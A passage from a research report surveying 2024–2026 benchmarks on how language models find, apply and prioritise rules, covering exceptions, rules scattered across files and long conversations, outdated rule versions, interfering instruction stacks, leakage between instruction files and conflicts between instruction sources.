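| Exception | 34.6% |

Rules with exceptions scored lowest, but only about one point below reversed rules. The scenarios use rules with exceptions 82 times, so a few hard scenarios could have produced that difference. The score also counts a rule as a failure whether the model never cited it or cited it and got it wrong. There is better evidence that exceptions are harder than conflicts, because that gap is eight points.

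A model can find the right exception and still apply it backwards. Under the rule in one case, unpaid fees accrue interest unless there is an effective written forbearance agreement, in which the creditor agrees to hold off. The story contains only an email promising to send a draft, so interest accrues. The model noted that there was no agreement, but treated this as a reason why no interest was due. In the terms that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use for professional guidance, it over-triggered the exception and so under-applied the rule.

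Models can also misjudge a rule's scope when the text contains no "unless". In a contract case from Zhao and colleagues, a clause protects commercial secrets and also other information designated as confidential. The model was asked whether all confidential information must be expressly designated. It applied the designation requirement to both kinds, although the requirement covers only the second.

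Of RuleWeaver's seven question types, models scored lowest on questions about which rule or outcome takes priority. The average answer score on these was 28.4 out of 100, with model averages ranging from 13.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 52.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models handled rules with built-in conflicts better than any other kind, but those rules specify which side wins, while a priority question can require the model to work out how separate rules interact. Questions about special cases had the highest average score, 43.5, even though rules with exceptions had the lowest rate of correct application. Each type had only 10 to 17 questions, so these averages are rough.

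### Finding a rule and applying it

The 11 models gave 1,056 answers in total, and 72.2% of these missed at least one needed rule. The other 290 or so cited all five needed rules, but 65.6% of them misapplied at least one rule they cited, so better rule-finding alone would still leave many wrong answers. Only about 100 of the 1,056 answers, or one in ten, cited every needed rule and applied every cited rule correctly.

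The division between choosing and applying rules is not exact. A model that cites all five needed rules may also cite a distractor, and the judge would probably count that as an incorrect application. Some of the 65.6% may therefore be cases of over-application. RuleWeaver doesn't score irrelevant citations separately, so it can't show how common they were.

Models also had trouble using one rule's conclusion in the next. In one scenario, a corrected disclosure removed the need to notify or escalate under one rule. The model reached this conclusion but ignored it when applying two later rules that depended on it. Among answers that cited all five needed rules, 74.9% had reasoning steps that were missing, wrong or unconnected. Average answer scores fell from 68.1 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps to 31.2 when it had four.

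Finding the rules seems to matter more in RuleArena than in RuleWeaver. In RuleArena's airline and basketball problems, accuracy rose almost in a straight line with recall. In RuleWeaver, the rank correlation between a scenario's average recall and its average answer score was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for precision was 0.66. The difference between the benchmarks partly reflects their tasks, because a missing baggage fee makes the total wrong, while an answer in prose can earn marks without every rule. The precision correlation is high partly because the same judge decides whether the model applied each rule correctly and awards the answer score, which includes marks for applying rules correctly.

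Missing the designated rule may matter less in other settings too. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) tested agents that receive policy clauses from search software. The search often failed to return the clause the benchmark designated as governing, but the clauses it returned still helped with the decision.

Yu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in RuleWeaver wherever they could and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which limits how far the recall figures apply to ordinary use. People would normally leave reasoning on for a case with five interacting rules, and results would probably improve, though perhaps not to perfection. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on identifying rules in files, and the best score was 62.47%.

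Recall also counts the rule numbers in the answer, but a model may use a rule without citing its number, or cite a rule that played no part in its conclusion. Some of the 15% that MiniMax missed without distractors may be rules it used but didn't cite. Human markers checked samples of the judge's total scores, with correlations from 0.755 to 0.842 across five models, but this check didn't cover the judge's verdicts on individual rules.

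### Correct decisions with incomplete grounds

A model can also reach the right decision through the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that should be rejected because the policy doesn't cover it. One answer rejects it for missing a deadline, although a valid waiver had removed that deadline. The same reasoning would wrongly reject a similar claim that the policy does cover.

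To find out how often correct decisions lack proper support, they collected 86,784 answers from six open-weight models in the DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 families. The cases concern policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, the last of these from RuleArena. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they had the models reason step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the claims in each model's written reasoning, and a program compared them with a reference. An answer has complete grounds only if it passes five checks:

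- It supports each judgement with the required rule.
- It correctly judges every condition.
- It supports those judgements with the facts of the case.
- It combines the judgements as the rules prescribe.
- It reaches the correct decision.

On average, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The figure ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5 27B to 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the larger model did better in all three families. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic one in 87.08% of cases.

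The most common problem, found in 44.5% of the incomplete answers, was that a judgement lacked its required rule. An answer can fail this check by leaving the rule out without using a wrong one instead, so the 40.2% is not the rate at which models relied on a wrong rule. The researchers also compared the rules that models applied with the reference set for some basketball prompts, but did not count this comparison in the completeness score.

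The standard is also stricter than a sound argument requires. In one contract case, the instructions were to answer "negative" if any condition was contradicted. The model correctly judged all three conditions, found one contradicted and answered "negative". Its reasoning was valid, but it failed because its final step didn't mention the other two conditions. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on combining judgements, the average fell only from 40.2% to 35.7%, so this kind of strictness explains a small part of the result. They also told the models to cover every condition and every applicable rule, which lowered the figure by no more than two points.

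Judge models rarely catch these gaps when the decision is right. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 automatic evaluators, including 15 judge models, the correct answers and had them score how complete the grounds were. The best had an AUC of 0.573, where guessing gives 0.5. In one case, a person's eligibility depended partly on whether an injury was likely to lead to discharge from the army. The model being judged wrote, "He lost a leg, likely discharged", although nothing in the case file established this. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which was correct for another reason. Three judge models put the probability that its grounds were complete at 90% or higher.

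## What changes when the rules are scattered through a long context?

RuleWeaver lists its 200 rules in the prompt, so a model doesn't have to search for them. In ordinary use, a rule may be in one file among dozens or in a message the user sent an hour ago, and the model has to find it before judging whether it applies. The BenchPreS models could list every stored preference, but each had only one memory of about 152 entries to read. A long context may also contain older versions of a rule, which the model has to tell apart from the current one.

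### Rules in a folder of files

RuleTrek, the October 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, contains 240 cases in six domains: tax, games, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy and the PostgreSQL database system. Each case comes with rule files in their original form, such as documents, tables, configuration files and program code. The facts are in separate files, such as spreadsheets, logs and messages. An agent can search the files and run code, but it has no internet access and must finish within 30 minutes and 200 steps.

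The answer key for each case includes a *rule graph*, which GPT-6-Astra extracted from the rule files and people corrected. It contains the rules that the case requires, nine on average, and the links between them. A link might record that one rule is an exception to another, or that one calculation needs the result of another. There are three tasks:

- *Identify the rules.* The agent gets the rule files, the facts and a question. It must list the rules needed and the links between them, but doesn't answer the question.
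- *Apply supplied rules.* The agent gets the correct rule graph and the facts, and answers the question.
- *Do both.* The agent gets the rule files and the facts, and has to find the rules and answer the question.

A judge model scores the first task on both the rules and the links. In the other two tasks, a wrong answer gets zero and a correct answer gets up to 100, depending on the reasoning behind it.

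GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average of the 11 models on every task, with 62.47% for identifying rules, 60.43% for applying supplied rules and 55.29% for doing both. Supplying the correct rules therefore raised its score by 5.14 points, compared with 2.7 to 10.1 points for the other ten models. The table breaks down GPT-6.1-Sol's results by domain.

| Domain | Identify the rules | Apply supplied rules | Do both | Gain from supplied rules |
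|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 57.8% | 43.1% | 26.9% | +16.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 64.8% | 56.8% | 47.8% | +9.0 |
| Software policy | 67.4% | 68.0% | 59.3% | +8.7 |
| Tax | 65.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% | +0.5 |
| PostgreSQL | 47.3% | 25.2% | 25.5% | −0.3 |
| Games | 67.8% | 69.2% | 72.0% | −2.8 |

The correct rules helped a lot in procurement and not at all in games or PostgreSQL. With only 30 to 48 cases per domain, the small differences may be noise. The PostgreSQL result also doesn't hold for every model, since GPT-5.5 rose there from 17.1% to 31.7%. Some of the tax rule files are the code of working tax calculators, which an agent can read or run directly. Having that code may be as useful as having a correct list of rules.

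The tax results also show how strict the identification score is. GPT-6.1-Sol scored only 65.4% for identifying the tax rules but 85.9% when it had to find them and answer the question, so it must often have reached the right answer without being able to reproduce the whole graph. An agent can lose marks for a missing link even if it has found every rule, so the 62.47% isn't comparable with RuleWeaver's recall, which counts only the rules cited from a list.

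### Finding the file but choosing the wrong rule

Yuan and colleagues also traced each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures on the combined task to its earliest decisive error. In 54.9% of them, the agent had the relevant material but chose a wrong, incomplete or overly broad set of rules. In the rest, it didn't find the material, applied the right rules incorrectly, or misreported the result.

This seems hard to reconcile with a gain of only five points from supplying the rules. An average score of 55.29% means that at most 45 of every 100 attempts failed, so choosing the wrong rules was the first error in up to 25 of them. If the agent had made no other errors in those attempts, supplying the correct rules should have fixed most of them. Many of these cases are probably hard at both stages, so an agent that has the correct rules still makes a mistake in applying them.

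Two attempts by Qwen3.8-Flash show the difference between the stages. In a tax case, a person has a long-term gain of $35,000 and a short-term loss of $5,000, and one rule says to combine them before working out the tax. The agent found the later rules in the calculation but missed that one, treated the loss as the whole result, and calculated a tax of $16,564. When it received the rules, it reached the correct figure of $15,644. In a game case, the same model found the right rule, which says that a protective spell ends the first time it saves a character, but applied it wrongly by treating the spell as still active after it had been used up.

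Cases with more rules are harder. The 11 models' average score on the combined task fell from 76.5% in cases with at most three rules to 23.6% in cases with 14 or more. But the number of rules can't be the whole explanation. Tax cases average 12 rules and PostgreSQL cases 14, yet models did far better on tax.

### Rules given earlier in a conversation

Users add rules during a conversation and expect the earlier ones to stay in force. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models keep following them, using 71 conversations of up to 20 turns in which a user asks questions about pictures. Between questions the user adds up to six rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S or using the word "like" in every response. A program checks each answer against all the rules given so far. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 81% of the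 rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth.

Later turns have more rules as well as more text, so this decline doesn't show that the models failed to use rules from earlier in the context. Epstein and colleagues therefore reran the test with all the rules repeated at the end of the context, and compliance rose by an average of 22.3 points.

| Model | Rules scattered | Rules also repeated at the end |
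|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

Repeating the rules removed almost nine-tenths of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures, so that model could nearly always follow them when they were restated at the end. It removed only half of Gemini's, which suggests that Gemini had trouble following the rules as well as finding them. The experiment doesn't show why repetition helped, because it moved the rules to the end, gathered them in one place and stated them twice, all at once.

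Multi-IF, another benchmark from 2024, extends IFEval's prompts to three turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that Multi-IF has 4,501 dialogues in eight languages. Each new turn adds a rule, and Kutomanov notes that all 14 models did worse with every turn. Compliance by o1-preview, for example, fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. The models also increasingly broke rules they had followed in earlier turns. The growing number of rules could cause this even if the models forgot nothing.

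### Fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used much longer conversations. They collected 1,446 rules from real chats, leaving out those that models usually follow without being asked, and built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An answer counted as correct only if a judge model found that it followed every rule in force at that turn.

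| How the user gives the rules | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start and two more later | 63% |
| Rules added or replaced at random turns | 27% |

The 63% figure comes partly from comparing one rule at turn 1 with three at turn 50. But giving the rules one at a time also made them harder to follow. Once the third rule had arrived, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had started with all three.

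When a conversation grew too long for a model, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could have included a rule from the first turn. That may be a simpler explanation for some models' decline, but it can't explain the decline in the last row of the table, where the user had always stated the current rules within the previous 15 turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, still lost 9% there.

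Canaverde and colleagues also tested conversations in which a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, then fell faster than it had after the first turn. The models could evidently adopt a new rule mid-conversation, but they didn't follow it for long. The judge checked only the rules in force, so it didn't penalize a model that followed the new rule but also kept following the old one.

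MMMT-IF, Multi-IF and SEQUOR use rules that apply to every answer after the user states them. A model that breaks one may have failed to notice the rule or to carry it out, but the rule had no condition to misjudge.

### Does the position of a rule still matter?

Research on older models found strong effects of position. In *Lost in the Middle*, as described by Kutomanov, models answered questions about a set of documents. They were most accurate when the needed passage was at the very beginning or end of the input and noticeably less accurate when it was in the middle. Position within a list also mattered, but the effect varied by model. When asked to include a list of words in a text, GPT-4 more often included the early ones, while Llama 3 8B more often included the late ones. In IFScale, models missed late rules noticeably more often than early ones when there were 150 to 200 rules, but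 at the highest counts the errors were spread evenly.

A rule may also share very few words with the case it governs, as the Wikipedia rule on disputed characterisations does. The NoLiMa benchmark tested this by removing the words that a question shares with the passage that answers it. According to Kutomanov, 13 models did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of them scored less than half their short-input accuracy. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

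There is less evidence about models from 2026, and it shows a smaller effect. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations of four to ten user turns. In 1,245 of the tasks, the user gives one to three rules about the form of the answer, and a program checks whether the final answer obeys them. The models followed rules from the opening turn as often as rules from the last one, and longer conversations didn't lower compliance. Compliance did fall sharply with more rules, from 33.4% of tasks passed with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

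The two results are compatible because SEQUOR's conversations are at least five times as long and most of its models are weaker. Xu and colleagues also had a strong model write the earlier replies in advance, whereas each model in SEQUOR continues from its own replies. If a SEQUOR model breaks a rule at turn 12, its context at turn 13 includes an example of breaking that rule, which may make it more likely to do so again.

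### Which version of a rule governs?

Suppose a shop owner tells a support bot to approve refunds of up to £50, later raises the limit to £75, and then lowers it to £60. A customer then asks for £70. The latest limit normally applies, so the bot should refuse. If it approves the refund under the £75 limit, it is following an old rule instead of the current one.

The most recent mention of a rule isn't always its current version. The owner might later remark that "last spring our limit was £75", which doesn't change the current limit, or propose a new limit that takes effect only when a partner agrees. A customer who announces a limit of £100 doesn't change the rule either, because users rank below the operator under OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

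Experiments on this problem mostly use facts instead of rules, but the structure is the same. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. They varied the number of values per category from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of that number:

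accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log₂ *n*

Here *n* is the number of values each category has had, and *a* and *b* differ between models. The score falls by about *b* points each time *n* doubles, so going from 10 values to 20 lowers it as much as going from 100 to 200. Wrong answers were often earlier values of the same category. With 100 updates, telling the models to forget the earlier ones raised the score by less than 10 points, and many of the errors then came from values just before that instruction.

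More updates also make the input longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46, so length isn't the only difficulty. But this test changed the number of answers required without changing the number of old values per category. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of old values more directly by giving GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters prompts of 320 lines. The models made errors when one variable had 64 old values, but none when the same number of lines contained no replaced values.

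Newer models vary widely in how well they recall the latest value. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) repeated the 46-category test on 39 models. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. The models recalled the first value better, with 96% accuracy at 50 values and 25% at 300. Across all the lengths tested, Claude 4.5 Opus scored about 91% of the maximum for recalling the latest value, GPT-5 about half, and o1 only 12%, even though o1 had the best score for recalling the first.

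The best models no longer have this problem when they track a single variable. When Guo and colleagues gave one variable 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. They also wrote 24 procurement and scheduling problems whose constraints change along the way, which is closer to a change of rules. Four reasoning models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts and gave no usable answer on the rest. A modern support bot should therefore have little trouble with three successive refund limits.

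Current models still fail when they must work out the present state from a long history. In one test, a log records 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between the slots of a warehouse, and the model must say what is where at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its attempts reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state instead of the log. Each move depends on earlier ones, so the task is more like a long calculation than a choice between two versions of a rule.

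A smaller test is more relevant to changes that need approval. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly when some operations in a log took effect only once a later line confirmed them, and 16 of 17 when each effect appeared in the log where it happened. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a policy file with many pending amendments would pose the same difficulty.

Mentioning an old version of a rule again can also make a model more likely to use it. Guo and colleagues took a remark that called an old preference out of date and moved it closer to the final question. Qwen2.5 7B then returned an old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o made no such errors wherever the remark appeared.

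### When search software doesn't fetch the rule

When search software gives a model only a few passages from a rulebook, the governing rule may not be among them. The model then can't choose that rule, however good its judgement is.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, measured how often searches miss relevant provisions in South Korean fire-safety law. Their benchmark, SearchFireSafety, has 4,467 legal provisions and 876 questions that people sent to the government. Fire officials answered the questions and cited the provisions they relied on. Searching by keywords found 23% of the relevant provisions in the first ten results. Searching by meaning found 54%, and also following the citations between provisions raised this to 55%. Even in the first 50 results, the best method found only 75%.

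In one example, a person asks whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a floor is "windowless", which affects what fire equipment the building needs. The search easily finds the provision that defines a windowless floor. But that provision takes its definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act. The decree is harder to find because it doesn't mention windowless floors.

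Chae and colleagues then tested what models do when such a provision is missing. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that need two linked provisions, gave the models only one of them, and offered "cannot be determined" as an option. GPT-4o chose another option 28% of the time, and four open-weight models did so 46% to 57% of the time. With both provisions, the five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. Further training on legal text made two of the models more accurate with both provisions but less likely to choose "cannot be determined" when one was missing. Newer models may be more cautious.

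### When it fetches a look-alike as well

Search software can also return similar rules along with the one that applies, and the model may then pick the wrong one. SearchFireSafety doesn't test this, because it gives models only relevant provisions. The best recent evidence comes from RuleTrek, where GPT-6.1-Sol most often failed by choosing the wrong rules from material it already had. Yuan and colleagues also found that models merged separate game rules for fast, normal and slow travel, which apply under different conditions. The older models in RuleArena made a similar mistake with the three versions of basketball's mid-level exception.

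The similar passages that Zhao and colleagues added to their cases did no harm, but those passages had no bearing on the decision. The rule for slow travel looks like the rule for fast travel and would apply if the travellers slowed down. A near-copy of a rule with a different condition is probably more likely to mislead the model than a passage on the same topic. To test this, an experiment would have to keep the applicable rule in every context, replace unrelated passages with near-copies of the same length, and record which rule the model used.

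An outdated version of a rule may be the hardest look-alike to reject, because it can match the question as well as the current version. South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that commercial search engines often rank pages from the old code first because people have clicked on them for years. Their own collection includes only the law in force on 30 April 2025, so their figures don't include errors that old versions would cause.

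## When several rules bear on one answer, does one win or do they mix?

A model that follows an outdated rule has at least followed only one. When several rules bear on the same answer, they can also affect one another. Researchers call many of these effects blending, interference or leakage, but the words cover four different things. The shop's support bot could show all of them:

- *A mixed output.* One rule asks for formal emails and another for playful texts, and the bot writes an email that is half formal and half playful.
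- *A side effect.* The bot obeys a rule to keep emails under 20 words and leaves no room for the order number.
- *Leakage.* The owner adds notes on choosing suppliers, and the bot's refund decisions change.
- *A clash.* One rule says to sign with the owner's name and another says never to name staff, so one of them has to yield.

In this report, blending means only mixed outputs and leakage. It excludes side effects, which leave a rule under-applied, and clashes, where the error is dropping the wrong rule.

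### When obeying one rule breaks another

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, studied side effects with 24 short rules, such as "output valid JSON", "at most 50 words" and "include an Assumptions heading". They gave three models requests for advice along with random stacks of 1 to 20 rules, drawn from the 22 that a program could check. The table shows the share of rules followed.

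| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

No model could have scored 100% on the longest stacks of rules, because Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove rules that exclude each other. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 are contradictory, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Nine of the 15 involve JSON, a data format that encloses everything in braces and quotation marks. It follows from their list that any answer to a stack of 20 rules must break two to four of them, so the highest possible score is 80% to 90%, depending on the stack.

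In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight rules and returned 29 words of valid JSON. The answer mentioned a year and used the word "therefore", as required, but it broke the other four rules. It had no separate "Summary:" line or Assumptions heading, its first line was longer than ten words, and it used capital letters where none were allowed. Anand and Chattaraj say that choosing JSON made all four rules impossible to follow, but their list of impossible pairs includes only the summary line and the heading. The model could have followed the other two in JSON by using lowercase labels and putting a line break after the opening brace.

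To find such avoidable failures, they measured how much worse each pair does than its two rules would predict:

interaction = P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A*) × P(*B*)

P(*A*) and P(*B*) are the success rates of each rule alone, and P(*A* and *B*) is how often the model follows both when they appear together. A negative value means that the rules get in each other's way. These are some of the worst pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving out the impossible ones:

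| Pair of rules | Each alone | Both, predicted | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets; an Assumptions section with at least two items | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Valid JSON; exactly three numbered citations | 100%, 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Exactly three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |
| At most 50 words; a Reasoning heading | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |

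An answer can satisfy the first pair by including the assumptions among the five bullets, but Sonnet never managed it. Depending on the model, 23 to 34 of the possible pairs did significantly worse than predicted. Another 27 to 48 did better, often because one rule made the other easier to follow, as when a required section gave the model somewhere to put its sources.

The conflicting pairs don't fully explain the collapse. GPT-5-mini had the fewest of the three models but by far the steepest decline, so much of that decline seems to come from the number of rules, as in the tests of longer lists.

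Anand and Chattaraj also tried having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack once as a remedy. It grouped the rules by type, merged overlapping ones, noted which of two conflicting rules had priority, and formatted the result as a checklist. With 8 to 20 rules, the rewritten version raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11.0 points on average and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's own score fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Padding the prompt with extra words or sorting the rules without rewriting them barely helped the weaker models, so the rewriting itself seems to matter. Even with the rewritten version, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of the rules in stacks of 20.

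### Can an irrelevant entry change a score?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, looked for leakage in career-ops, an open-source agent that evaluates job descriptions for a job seeker. Its instructions are spread over many text files, which end up together in the model's context. Headings may separate the subjects, but nothing in the design of current language models stops the text under one heading from influencing other tasks.

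The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rated each job from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. Lin and Liu tracked one of these, how well the candidate's CV matched the job. The agent scored 12 job descriptions three times each with the original files, and three more times each after each of three edits, for 144 trials. The average score with the original files was 2.72.

| Edit | Change in average score | 95% confidence interval | Effect size *d* |
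|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 lines on evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add a "Professional Chef" entry to the shared rules file | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 | 0.63 |
| Change heading levels, emoji markers and section order | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 | −0.29 |

None of the 12 jobs was related to cooking, but the chef entry raised the score for 8 of them. None of the edits changed a recommendation. Lin and Liu argue that such shifts are still a risk, because ordinary checks cover only the final decisions and a deployed agent makes thousands of them. A shift of 0.17 could matter for a job near a cut-off or in a close ranking.

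The effect size makes the shift look larger than it is. By the usual conventions, 0.63 is a medium to large effect, but here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across the 12 jobs, which was about 0.27 points. The scores varied far more between jobs, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the shift was only about a seventh of that. The evidence that the shift is real is also borderline, since a paired *t*-test gives *t* = 0.63 × √12 ≈ 2.2, or a *p*-value of about 0.05. The experiment used only one model, one agent and one edit of each kind, so the result could easily be specific to this chef entry.

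A more basic problem is where Lin and Liu put the entry. They added it, with a note on evaluating culinary jobs, to a table the agent uses to recognise different types of role. That table is in the shared rules file, which the scoring task reads, and they chose the CV score as their main measure because it depended more directly on the table than any other dimension did. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant row in a relevant table can shift a result, but it isn't clear evidence that instructions for one task leak into another.

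The recipe module was a fairer test of leakage because it described a separate task, and it had no detectable effect. With so few jobs, though, the interval includes a drop of up to 0.19 points. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, also found no leakage when they tested *skills*, files that each tell a coding agent how to do one job. Adding a skill for a different job didn't change how well seven models followed the first skill's rules, although a count of rules followed could miss a small shift in a score. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), however, reports that descriptions of irrelevant skills interfere with an agent's choice of skill and its work on the task. Leakage is therefore plausible, but the chef entry is weak evidence for it.

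### Rules that can't both hold

When two rules exclude each other, the model needs an order of priority. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the standard order, in which system messages outrank user messages, followed by earlier conversation and then tool output. In one of its 3,538 examples, the system message is an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's text, but the user asks for a Spanish translation of the text. The correct response is to extract the verbs.

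GPT-4o scored 91.9 on average when all the instructions came in one message and none conflicted, but 70.0 when lower-ranked instructions contradicted higher-ranked ones. Llama 3.1 70B's average fell from 92.3 to 14.0. The models were more likely to follow strictly worded instructions, whatever their rank, and stating the order of priority in the system message did not noticeably help.

These models are now old, and newer ones do very well when there are only two ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ManyIH-Bench, which has up to 12 ranks. Each instruction carries a number, and the prompt explains that the lower number wins. In a typical coding task, the model gets 12 style rules, some of which clash, such as three different rules for indenting code. It must work out which six win, follow all six, and write a working program.

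The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%. Those figures are low partly because one broken rule fails the whole task. In the coding half, GPT-5.4 followed all six winning style rules 67.9% of the time. If it followed each rule independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 94%.

Working out which rule takes priority is hard in itself. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning rules constant while adding losing ones. Going from 6 ranks with no clashes to 12 ranks with up to 11 clashes lowered accuracy by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9% at high reasoning effort. The notation also affected results, though it shouldn't have. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points when higher numbers, rather than lower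 ones, meant higher priority.

In most products, nobody numbers the rules, so a model may favour one because of where it appears. Huang and colleagues tested this in a pilot for Harness-IF, separate from their main test of coding agents. They took four pairs of contradictory style rules and put the two rules of each pair in different places, then swapped them so that neither rule had an advantage. The pilot had 916 runs on nine models, all older than the best in the main test. With five places to rank and 1 as the highest, the average ranks were:

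| Where the rule appeared | Average rank |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project file | 2.22 |
| User's instruction | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 3.78 |
| Skill description | 4.56 |

The user's instruction tied with the system prompt, but it comes last in the context, so it would have won outright if models simply obeyed the most recent rule. The tie also differs from the standard order, which puts the system prompt above the user. A low rank for a place doesn't mean that models generally ignore rules there, since in the main test they followed rules in skill descriptions slightly more often than rules in system prompts. The ranking is an average, and only six of the nine models showed the same pattern individually.

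In all 889 runs that didn't end in an error, one rule clearly won. But the two rules in each pair excluded each other, so these runs are weak evidence about whether rules mix.

### How often do models produce a mixture?

There is much less evidence about mixed outputs than about side effects or clashes. Benchmarks for side effects and clashes have thousands of automatically checked answers, while mixed outputs mostly appear as a minor category in studies of something else. None of these studies measures how often a distractor rule affects part of an otherwise correct answer, as in the refund email with a line of code in it.

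The most direct test found that one set of rules usually wins. Razmara and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of skills for the same job, such as two ways of writing a commit message, the note that explains a change to a program. Each skill had six rules and a worked example. One rule in each skill contradicted a rule in the other. The other five were compatible, and three of those had no counterpart in the other skill. The prompt told the model to follow every rule of every skill.

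The seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when only that skill was loaded. With both skills loaded, they followed 61% or 62%. In 45% to 78% of outputs, depending on the model, they followed all three of the rules unique to one skill and none of those unique to the other. In one commit message, for example, Qwen3-4B began with the ticket number and included the component and rollback lines that one skill required. It left out the other skill's "Why" and "Risk" lines, although it could have included them too.

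The correct answer here combined the two skills, so the models failed by not mixing them. The worked examples seem to be the main reason. Each example showed an output that followed only one skill, and the models copied its format. When Razmara and colleagues removed the examples, the share of outputs in which one skill took over fell to between 7% and 41% in the six models they retested. The models did follow both skills' rules in database queries, where each skill governed a different part of the same statement. One skill took over in at most 19% of any model's outputs on that task.

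In ordinary use, an agent may never read both files. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) distinguishes *substitution*, where the agent uses the other skill instead, from *interference*, where it uses the right skill but still loses some of its requirements. According to Razmara and colleagues, most losses in that study came from runs that never opened the first skill. When Claude Code used both, it met the requirements found only in the first skill about 8 points less often than when that skill was installed alone.

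Mixtures are more common when the instructions are broad enough to have a middle ground. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas with equal authority, such as a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider. The models then answered ordinary questions, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. A judge model sorted the answers:

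| What the answer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Took one persona's side | 45% |
| Combined both into one position | 30% |
| Presented the two views separately | 23% |
| Declined to answer or asked which persona to follow | 2% |

The 30% is the highest rate of mixing in any of these studies, but the prompts invited compromise by telling the model to answer as a single person with both personas. Since neither persona had priority, a compromise may also have been the best answer. Of the combined answers, 35% leaned towards one side. Half of all the answers never mentioned that the personas conflicted, although the models nearly always raised the conflict when asked directly whether the two were compatible. A user who had saved two conflicting preferences might therefore never learn that the model had resolved the conflict for them.

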